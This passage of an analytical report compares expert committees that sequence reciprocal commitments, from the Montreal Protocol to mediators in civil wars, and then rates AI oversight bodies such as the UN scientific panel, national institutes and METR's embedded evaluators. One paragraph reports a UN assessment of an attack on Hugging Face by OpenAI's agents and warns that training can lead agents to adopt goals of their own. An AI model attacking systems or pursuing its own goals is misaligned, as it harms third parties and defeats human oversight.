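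The money was easier to divide into steps. Governments agreed on a fund of up to $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the Protocol. The Chinese and Indian delegates said they would recommend joining. At a meeting a year later, China announced that it would join and the fund was increased to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined in 1992.

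### How the treaty links cuts to money

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person a year may delay its cuts by ten years. Its use may rise in the meantime but must stay below that limit.

Governments agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries finance. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying. Control of the fund was sensitive. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that when the American delegation pointed out that the United States would contribute 25% of the money, Stephen Yong of Malaysia replied that developing nations would not accept "environmental colonialism". The fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from industrial countries. If it can't reach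 consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group.

Article 5 also states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps but can't comply because this help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other governments must then consider the case at their next meeting. Until they do, nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.

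The 2015 Iran deal had nothing like this, and no one certified that the promised sanctions relief had arrived. But even under the Montreal Protocol, governments rather than experts decide whether the help was adequate. They decide by the same double majority, which prevents donors from declaring their own payments sufficient and recipients from excusing themselves from their commitments.

Industrial countries therefore moved first on cuts and money, and developing countries could watch them for years before their own cuts began. But during negotiations in Copenhagen in November 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

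The donors' main protection was that the fund paid for one project at a time. DeSombre describes how the committee rejected the project agencies' first work programmes because they were confusing and overlapped. China later asked for money to convert a factory making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other halon factories. The treaty's wording allowed such funding, but the committee stopped it. The committee came to require countries to show that their total consumption would fall, and it refused to pay for closing or converting plants built after August 1995.

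### From a panel's report to a new deadline

Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty's drafters provided for periodic assessments because the link between the chemicals and ozone loss was still uncertain in 1987. Governments must review the controls at least every four years. They created four panels to help and later merged two, leaving three that cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion, and technology and economics.

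The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel matters most for the timetable because it reports on whether substitutes exist. It publishes a list of the expertise it lacks, and governments nominate people to fill the gaps. Its specialist committees study particular uses of the chemicals. The panel contributes to the major assessments and also reports on alternatives every year, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004).

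The panel also advises on the funding side of the exchange. In July 2026 governments discussed its estimate of how much the fund would need for 2027–2029 and asked for a supplementary report, according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the disarmament commission examined only what the paramilitaries did.

Once governments have an assessment, they can tighten the controls through what the treaty calls an adjustment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the procedure:

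1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. Governments try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
3. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty, notifies every member. Six months later the new limit normally binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

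Parliaments don't have to ratify adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, and the 1990 adjustments took effect in about eight months. DeSombre finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about this procedure, since most environmental treaties either let governments opt out of new rules or require them to ratify each one.

Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to include countries that together accounted for at least half of consumption. Consumption was concentrated in rich countries, so they could block any change by themselves. The double majority agreed in 1990 gave developing countries the same power.

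Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new one, governments must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. A majority can therefore speed up a commitment that a country has already made, but cannot impose a new one on it. Adjustable capability thresholds for AI would probably need a similar limit.

### The successive deadlines for CFCs

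The table shows the limits on consumption of the five CFCs that the treaty originally covered. The limits are percentages of 1986 consumption for industrial countries and of average 1995–97 consumption for developing countries.

| Schedule | Freeze | Interim limits | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries, agreed in Montreal, 1987 | July 1989 | 80% from July 1993; 50% from July 1998 | None |
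| Industrial countries, agreed in London, 1990 | July 1989 | 50% from 1995; 15% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Industrial countries, agreed in Copenhagen, 1992 | July 1989 | 25% from 1994 | 1996 |
| Developing countries | July 1999 | 50% from 2005; 15% from 2007 | 2010 |

Before the London meeting, an international assessment had confirmed that CFCs caused the severe ozone losses over Antarctica and found that ozone was also declining over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. All the governments had this evidence, but they disagreed about how quickly to phase out CFCs. Thirteen countries declared that they would do so by 1997, and the European Commission said it had only reluctantly accepted the slower schedule, which ended in 2000. The scientists could show that halving CFC use was not enough, but the choice between 1997 and 2000 also depended on what governments would ask of their industries.

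According to India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row*, delegates in 1992 reviewed a new assessment by more than 100 scientists from 28 countries. Tolba told them that ozone depletion had now reached northern Europe and parts of North America, Australia and New Zealand. That November, in Copenhagen, governments moved the final date to 1996, a year earlier than even the thirteen had wanted in 1990.

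Developing countries did not have to follow. Their cuts fall ten years after those in the London schedule, so the Copenhagen decision widened the gap between developed and developing countries' final dates from ten years to fourteen. The treaty required governments to review developing countries' situation, including whether they had received the promised help, before applying tighter limits to them. Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, said in Copenhagen that a country like India could not compress its schedule further.

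A government has good reason to hesitate before joining a treaty whose deadlines other countries can later move. The review and the double majority made that risk easier to accept. They also made the timetable less responsive to the science, because the parties responded to the same evidence by bringing the end date forward for industrial countries but leaving it at 2010 for everyone else.

### Experts with employers

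Many critics have accused the ozone negotiations of bowing to industry, and some of the treaty's experts work for companies with a direct interest in their findings. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* lists a committee co-chair who is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer that makes some of the chemicals the treaty now restricts and some of their replacements.

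Substitutes would be hard to assess without industry members, because much of the practical knowledge is inside the companies. DeSombre cites research by Owen Greene suggesting that these members also made their companies more likely to adopt the new technology. Oil and gas representatives who had studied alternatives to halons later changed how their own companies fought fires. But a company that sells a substitute may exaggerate how ready the product is, and one that still depends on the old chemical may understate it. Including both kinds of company helps only if they don't share an interest, such as keeping a competitor's product out of the report.

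Governments have responded mainly with disclosure rules. They adopted a code of conduct for panel members in 1996, updated its disclosure rules in 2006, and added conflict-of-interest guidelines in 2012 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIV/8*). Members publicly declare their interests, so governments can at least take an expert's employer into account when they read a report.

The panels also face pressure over exemptions. Governments can permit continued use of a banned chemical if they agree that the use is essential. The technology panel evaluates each request, but the governments decide, and they have refused some.

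The hardest case has been methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil before planting. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records a 1995 agreement that industrial countries would end most uses by 2010, except for critical agricultural uses. In 1997 governments brought the date forward to 2005. As the new date approached, the United States requested large exemptions for its growers. Governments failed to agree on the requests in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, where they allowed the United States to use about 35% of its 1991 amount in 2005. Later in 2004 they also revised the working procedures of the committee that evaluates the requests.

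With exemptions, one use that is hard to replace need not delay the deadline for all the others. But exemptions also move the bargaining from the date to the list of exceptions, where a panel's technical finding affects particular farmers and companies and the panel is likely to face more pressure.

### Why CFCs were an easier case than most

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could profit from the ban by selling replacements. American companies also expected strict rules at home and preferred an international treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too.

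DeSombre disputes the usual claim that substitutes for CFCs were already available in 1987. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, once treaty negotiations were under way. In 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for several uses. Many later substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so it made no sense for companies to develop them until the treaty guaranteed a market. The first deadlines seem to have led companies to develop the substitutes that let governments choose earlier deadlines, so a panel that had considered only what was on sale in 1987 would have been too pessimistic.

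Trade rules gave countries another reason to join, because members could trade the controlled chemicals only with one another. A country that imported its CFCs risked losing its supply if it stayed out. China and India could make their own, so the trade rules put less pressure on them, and the fund mattered more to them.

Letting countries phase out CFCs at different times caused problems. CFCs that were still legal in some countries became contraband in others, and by the late 1990s they were the second most valuable contraband, after narcotics, at some American ports. Developing countries also had an incentive to use more CFCs before their freeze, because higher consumption in 1995–97 would raise their later limits. DeSombre worried in 2000 that their growing production would let them demand more money before they stopped. Malaysia had already said it would have to delay its phase-out without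 further funding. DeSombre nevertheless thinks the treaty would have been politically impossible without different deadlines.

Developing countries largely phased out CFCs by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the five CFCs first controlled by the Montreal Protocol, had been rising again since about 2012. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. The scientists detected the rise by measuring the air at distant monitoring stations, without access to any factories.

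## Which conditions make such a body effective?

Nobody appears to have tested what makes neutral expert committees effective, so a list of conditions has to come from comparing cases. Eight conditions seem plausible, and the table rates six cases on each. The ratings are judgements, and knowing how each case ended makes it hard to judge fairly.

| Condition | Reparations, 1924 | Northern Ireland, 1995–2005 | Atomic control, 1946 | Test ban, 1958 | Iran, 2015 | Ozone, since 1987 |
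|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides prefer the exchange to the standoff | Yes | Mostly | No | For a pause | Until 2018 | Yes |
| The mandate leaves out the hardest question | Yes: total debt | Yes: British army | Yes: politics | Yes: who orders inspections | Yes: past weapons research | Yes: the deadlines |
| Members are acceptable to all | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | At first | Yes |
| The parties take the proposal as a whole | Yes | No | No | Briefly | Yes | No |
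| Someone can see and check each step | Yes | Only the commission | At mines, not at isotope plants | Not underground | Iran's steps only | Mostly |
| A sponsor has money or leverage | Yes | Some | No | No | Over Iran only | Yes |
| There is a rule for disputed breaches | Yes | No | Not agreed | No | For Iran's breaches only | Yes |
| The public learns enough to believe the findings | Yes | Too little | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
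| Result | Ruhr exchange completed, 1925 | IRA disarmed, 2005 | Talks failed | Tests paused until 1961 | Exchange completed, 2016; US left, 2018 | CFCs largely gone by 2010 |

### A bargain that both sides want

None of these committees persuaded an unwilling government to make the exchange. The scientists' unanimous report of 1946, for instance, did not make the Soviet Union want the plan on offer. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar pattern across arms control. Most states have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible, but the nuclear powers have kept them because they are also far more useful.

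The Dawes Committee found a smaller exchange for two governments that wanted different settlements. So a committee may be able to start before the parties agree on an outcome, provided that some exchange exists which both would prefer to the standoff. Both must also continue to prefer it, and the United States did not after it elected a president who wanted a different deal with Iran.

All six mandates left out the hardest question, including those of the committees that failed, so this omission can't be what separates success from failure. It was probably necessary in 1924, since the French and British members might never have signed a report that named a total debt. In Northern Ireland the omission did harm, because the mandate didn't cover the steps by the British army that the IRA was waiting for. A committee can safely leave out a question that both sides are able to postpone, but if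 one side's next step depends on the answer, the two sides will deadlock over that question instead.

Northern Ireland also provides the best argument for accepting a proposal as a whole. John Major took up the Mitchell report's brief remark about an election and, as republicans saw it, discarded the rest. A timetable balances one side's concessions against the other's, so a government that picks out the parts it likes will probably restart the original dispute. Governments have revised the ozone treaty piece by piece for more than thirty years, but there rich and poor countries can each block a revision, so neither group can easily upset the balance.

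### Does neutrality help?

Stroup (2026) argues that mediators need the parties to see them as legitimate to gain access and build trust. The same is presumably true of committees. This does not mean that committee members should have no preferences, and there is a well-known argument that a neutral go-between may be less credible than a biased one.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, imagines a government deciding how much to concede to a rival that may or may not be willing to fight. A go-between has some information about the rival's willingness. If the government believes the go-between's warning that the rival will fight, it concedes more and war becomes less likely, whether or not the warning is true. A go-between who cares only about peace will therefore always give the warning. Because the government knows this, it ignores the warning even when it is true.

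With the values Kydd uses in his figures, the temptation to give a false warning is strong. Suppose the go-between thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival would rather accept the status quo than fight. If the government believes whatever it hears, an honest report leaves a 20% risk of conflict, while a false warning leaves about 3%. The go-between will be honest only if they also care how much the government gives away. Under the formulas, a go-between who minds war exactly as much as the government does must value the government's share of the prize at least 78% as highly as the government does. Above 138%, they hide a real danger to prevent a concession.

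Kydd gives two examples. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Neither go-between was neutral, so the examples don't illustrate the theory's surprising claim about neutral ones. Kydd also cites a scholar who doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side or that the invasion threat mattered much.

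An expert committee that certifies each side's steps has a reason to approve a doubtful step if its members mainly want to preserve the agreement. A party that suspects this will give the certificate less weight. Choosing members who favour one side would not help, because both sides need to believe the result.

Kydd seems to agree. Oestman and Wilson (2023), in *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, describe his later model (2006), in which the parties doubt each other's compliance and a third party can reassure them only if it is unbiased. They tested a version of this idea on 144 people at Rice University. Two groups first competed by destroying each other's lottery tickets. Members of one group could then send money to members of the other, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Half the time an accident destroyed some or all of the returned money,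 and in some sessions a computer reported whether this had happened.

People sent more on average when the computer always told the truth than when it lied half the time in the other player's favour, but the difference could well have been chance (p = 0.11). The difference in how much the other players returned was just short of significance (p = 0.06), and Oestman and Wilson call their results weak. A clearer finding was that people returned more under the unreliable monitor than with no monitor. Nomikos (2019), in *Perceptions of Bias and Local Level Peacekeeping*, found better evidence for neutrality in Mali, where UN peacekeepers increased cooperation between groups more than French or Malian forces did, apparently because people thought the UN was less biased.

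Other researchers have tried to defend neutral mediators. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept Kydd's reasoning but argue that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying, because journalists may expose them. In *Biased Mediation*'s model, the parties accept a biased mediator only if the bias is moderate, and a biased mediator they accept does as well as a neutral one. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, goes further, arguing that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, though the evidence is qualitative.

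The statistics on civil wars mostly favour mediators with some bias. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) reports that in conflicts between 1989 and 2003, mediators who leaned towards the government were particularly good at producing settlements. The explanation differs from Kydd's. A government fears that rebels will exploit the recognition and power a settlement gives them, and rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator friendly to the government. Biased mediators also produced agreements with more power-sharing and outside security guarantees. Svensson still sees a role for neutral mediators, such as starting talks or persuading a powerful friend of one side to mediate.

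Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, studied mediation between 1989 and 2005 and found that having two mediators, one leaning towards each side, made an agreement more likely, at least when the team was small. The Dawes Committee worked a little like this, since Dawes was close to the French and Owen Young dealt with the Germans. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) reports that mediators with strong diplomatic knowledge of the parties were also more likely to secure a peace agreement.

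Most of this research is about mediators in wars, so it applies to technical committees only by analogy. It suggests that a committee drafting a timetable could include people known to favour one side, as long as both sides have such sympathisers on it. A committee that certifies compliance has a stronger need for members who favour neither side and whose reputations could survive the agreement's collapse.

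### Money and outside guarantees

A sponsor seems to matter most when one side has to give something up well before it gets anything back. Foreign lenders filled this role for Germany in 1924, and the ozone fund does so for developing countries. The nuclear powers needed no sponsor for their pause in testing, which was parallel and reversible.

The best figures on outside help come from civil wars, where a side that disarms may not survive a betrayal. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. In six of them, an outside power guaranteed the parties' safety while they carried out a settlement, and all six settlements lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 35 wars ended in a settlement. This comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because 24 of those 35 wars never reached serious negotiations. The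 difference is still large among the wars that did, where all six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. Having a mediator made no statistically significant difference.

Walter's explanation challenges the hope that small steps will be enough. Armies can disarm gradually and in turn, but at some point each becomes too weak to defend itself, and its enemy only has to wait until then to attack. An outside power can protect them during that period if it has its own interest in the peace, has enough force to punish a violation, and shows that it means to stay, for instance by stationing troops.

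The perfect score warrants caution. Walter counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace. This is circular, but it affects at most the two strongest guarantees, both in Lebanon. Walter also notes that a guarantee works only when both sides already want an alternative to war. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) found that outside guarantees did not ensure lasting peace after mediated agreements, but that power-sharing made it more likely. The type of promise may also matter. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a King's College London thesis, concludes that promising protection works less well than deploying troops with orders to provide it.

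Agreements are often easier to sign than to carry out. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), reports that 62% of civil-war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of them. Negotiations almost always succeeded when a third party helped to "enforce or verify" the transition. This is encouraging for expert committees, which can verify, but it doesn't show that verification would be enough without troops to enforce the bargain. The IRA disarmed with outside witnesses and no foreign army to protect it, but it could have bought more guns later.

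### Checking steps and judging breaches

A committee can do little with a step that nobody can observe, but observation doesn't always require an agreed inspector. Without one, governments monitored the partial test ban of 1963 and scientists detected the new CFC-11 emissions.

At a two-day event at Uppsala University in April 2026, two groups of researchers studied how arms control treaties provide for checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states say. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, is at the lowest level and has no oversight.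 Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

These figures are based on what governments wrote down, so they can't show whether oversight made anyone comply. The top level also seems to include different kinds of checking. The researchers list the SALT treaties of the 1970s, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as examples of independent inspection, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that the two governments relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. The researchers also conclude that verification requires mutual trust when mutual vulnerability is high, but they did not measure trust.

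*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access, the inspectors' independence, how automatically inspections begin, provisions for each state's own surveillance, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions such as the ban on biological weapons, which scored only 18.82. Wan, Miars and colleagues think the political conditions of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does.

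START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF treaty (53.74) scored highest. Under all three, Washington and Moscow inspected each other, so two rivals of similar strength can apparently arrange thorough checks without a neutral body. The ranking can't show how much independence matters, however, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and gave independence less weight than access or automatic triggers. A high score also doesn't mean that an agreement will last. The Iran deal came fourth, at 48.82, but the United States soon left it.

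Even good inspections produce disputes, so the parties need to know what happens after an accusation. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A rule that suspends retaliation while somebody investigates might prevent this kind of collapse, at least in peacetime. The arbitrators of 1924 could have done that for reparations. The Iran deal's rules were also detailed, but they mainly protected one side.

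How much the public needs to know seems to depend on what its leaders have to defend. A vague report of IRA disarmament was enough for David Trimble in 2001 but not in 2003, when an election was approaching. More disclosure is not always possible, because the information that proves compliance may also show a rival where to attack. Lamberth and Scharre cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this basic problem of arms control. A committee should therefore agree with both sides in advance on what it will publish, which the Northern Ireland commission failed to do.

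### When governments listen to experts

A committee's members also have to agree with each other. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of experts with recognised authority in a field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. Governments turn to such experts when they are unsure what their choices will lead to, and the experts can then change how governments see their own interests.

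The issue covers five groups that fit the definition and two that nearly do, in fields including nuclear arms control, whaling, banking and the ozone layer. The contributors compared policymakers before and after experts became active, and countries with and without active experts. They found that experts had influenced how governments framed problems and which policies they chose, but that the balance of power limited how far governments followed the experts. In a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, John Ikenberry found that experts could agree only in areas removed from politics.

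The nuclear talks fit this fairly well, since the seismologists agreed in 1958 but not in late 1959, when more depended on their answers. However, the members of an epistemic community want a particular policy, so they are not neutral in every sense, and a party that opposes the policy may reject them however good their science is. The idea also has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research consists of single case studies of scientists.

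### Few cases, and famous ones

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions, especially when two of them are talks between largely the same governments. The six are also famous, often because they produced results, and little has probably been written about committees whose reports both governments quietly shelved.

Governments may also appoint experts when exhaustion, as in 1923, or public pressure, as in 1958, has already made them ready to settle. This could make committees look effective even if they had no effect. Suppose that the parties are ready to settle in 50 of 100 deadlocks, and that 80% of these deadlocks and 10% of the others end in a settlement, with or without a committee. If governments appoint 20 committees, 18 of them where the parties are ready, 73% of the deadlocks with a committee will end in a settlement, compared with 38% of those without one.

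Selection can also make committees look less effective than they are. If 18 of the 20 committees went to parties that were not ready, only 17% of the deadlocks with a committee would settle. Research on mediators suggests that both kinds of selection happen. Menninga notes that mediation tends to occur in conflicts that the parties could not resolve by themselves, while Svensson found that mediators from inside a country tend to take the easiest ones. Pospieszna and Schneider (2014), in *Dispute or Mediator*, confirm that the civil wars that received mediation between 1945 and 2004 were not a random sample. Nobody seems to know whether expert committees tend to get the easier or the harder disputes.

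The timing of events within a case gives a little evidence of whether the body mattered. The Northern Ireland commission was ready for four years before the IRA destroyed any weapons, so its availability clearly wasn't enough. In 1924 France and Belgium had to end their economic controls on dates that depended on the Reparation Commission's findings, which is better evidence that the arrangement mattered. A proper test would begin with a list of deadlocks instead of a list of committees. Walter did something similar for civil wars by including the 24 in which the two sides never seriously negotiated.

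## Which existing or proposed AI bodies could do the job?

No AI body has a mandate to set the order of reciprocal commitments between companies or between governments. The job is to propose an order, certify that the parties have taken their steps, and revise the timetable. Several bodies have part of what it requires. The ratings below are inferences from each body's mandate and access, because none has tried the job.

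| Body | Propose | Certify | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Its co-chairs avoid recommendations | Lacks access | Could supply evidence |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside its role | Lacks access | Could supply evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical steps | If companies cooperate | Technical steps |
| METR, an independent evaluator | Could advise | At Anthropic | Could advise |
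| Agency and licensed auditors (Amodei's plan) | For US companies | For US companies | For US companies |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Might set standards | Undecided | Undecided |
| US–China executive council (proposed) | If both governments agree | With inspectors | If both governments agree |
| Network of institutes under a conditional treaty (proposed) | Technical steps | If the treaty guarantees access | Technical steps |

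### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

The panel presented its first report to governments in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. A timetable for who should act first is a policy recommendation, so the panel could not propose one without abandoning that approach.

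The report had a mixed but fairly friendly reception. At a forum later that month, several participants told Tanner and colleagues that it had widened the UN's discussion beyond helping countries build AI capacity to include safety and security. Some saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The panel has a three-year remit, but governments have so far agreed to only one more meeting of the dialogue it informs, in New York in May 2027.

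In September the panel came closer to doing a certifier's work when it published an assessment of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the immediate lesson as the neglect of basic cybersecurity, and the graver concern as training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The brief also reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. So the panel can make findings about events at a named company. But this incident was already public, whereas a broken promise to delay a training run might leave no trace outside the company.

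Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Its experts review published research and, like the UN panel, leave policy to governments. Either group could tell a committee when new evidence has made a step too weak or a test obsolete. The ozone panels do this, and governments can then change the Montreal Protocol's deadlines, but AI has no comparable treaty.

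### Government institutes

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models and assess how people might misuse them. It has the technical staff that the UN panel lacks, and it has seen models before their release. But its access depends on the companies. *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* (The Business Times, September 2026) mentioned reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Companies could presumably also withhold evidence that they had broken a commitment.

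The American counterpart, long known as CAISI, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If it spent all of that on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ 40 people. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts other agencies in the lead and that it is unclear whether CAISI's evaluators would benefit.

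Giving an understaffed evaluator a deadline can make matters worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. In a reciprocal agreement, a rule like this would require one company to take its next step even though nobody had checked its rival's. It would be safer to delay the next step until the check is finished, and to have a second evaluator take over after a fixed period so that a slow one could not hold up the exchange indefinitely.

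Both institutes could probably judge a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they could not judge one between the United States and China, because each institute is part of a government that one side would not regard as neutral.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In October 2026, Anthropic took in six METR staff as embedded evaluators. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

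METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A similar rule could have helped the Northern Ireland disarmament commission in 2003. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

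This arrangement might already let METR certify some of Anthropic's promises, such as its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research. But thezvi doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI gives evaluators quite everything an employee would see, since both have intellectual property to protect.

Certifying a reciprocal commitment would also require comparable evidence from the other companies. The White House accord commits each signatory to an external auditor or evaluator, but it does not create a common one or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore both report compliance and mean quite different things by it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could solve this problem, although the companies would then be setting the standards used to judge them.

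METR has come closer than anyone to acting as a common certifier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies could not veto. Schelling's statistical bureau works in much the same way.

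But METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These terms were reasonable for a pilot that needed volunteers, but a committee that certifies reciprocal steps could not accept them, because it has to say whether each company has done its part.

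### An agency and licensed auditors

Amodei's proposed legislation would replace this goodwill with a legal duty. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. The embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies much as bank supervisors work inside large banks, could also come from the government or licensed private organisations.

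Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, adds that a qualified agency would set the plan's capability thresholds and the matching safeguards. Amodei suggests the renamed CAISI for this role. The agency could also lengthen the wait before companies use a new model to improve later ones. It would therefore propose and revise the steps, while the auditors certified them. Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, included a review at least yearly of which developers the rules should cover, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

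If Congress passed such a law, the American developers would no longer need a committee to settle who goes first, because the law would bind them all at once. It would not solve this problem for Chinese companies, which it would not cover. The plan may also not become law, since Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted.

Licensed auditors have some support in both US parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released draft bills that include "Independent Verification Organizations", according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Someone would still have to train the auditors and check their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says a working system requires, among other things, credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their numbers. It also proposes graded assurance levels, which would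 standardise what an audit can conclude. Both sides of a reciprocal agreement could then insist on the same level before a certificate triggered any commitment.

### The Manchester Compact and other international plans

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. He has proposed four safeguards: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risks, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI expects to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami later this month.

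Common standards would help a committee by defining what counts as a completed step. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably start with private talks instead of making a substantial move in Miami. None of his four safeguards specifies who must act first or requires anyone to slow down.

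Burnham also presented Britain as an "honest mediator" during his September visit to New York, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. On the same visit, he announced a partnership with the US Department of War on military AI. Beijing therefore has little reason to accept Britain as a judge, though Britain may still be useful as a convener.

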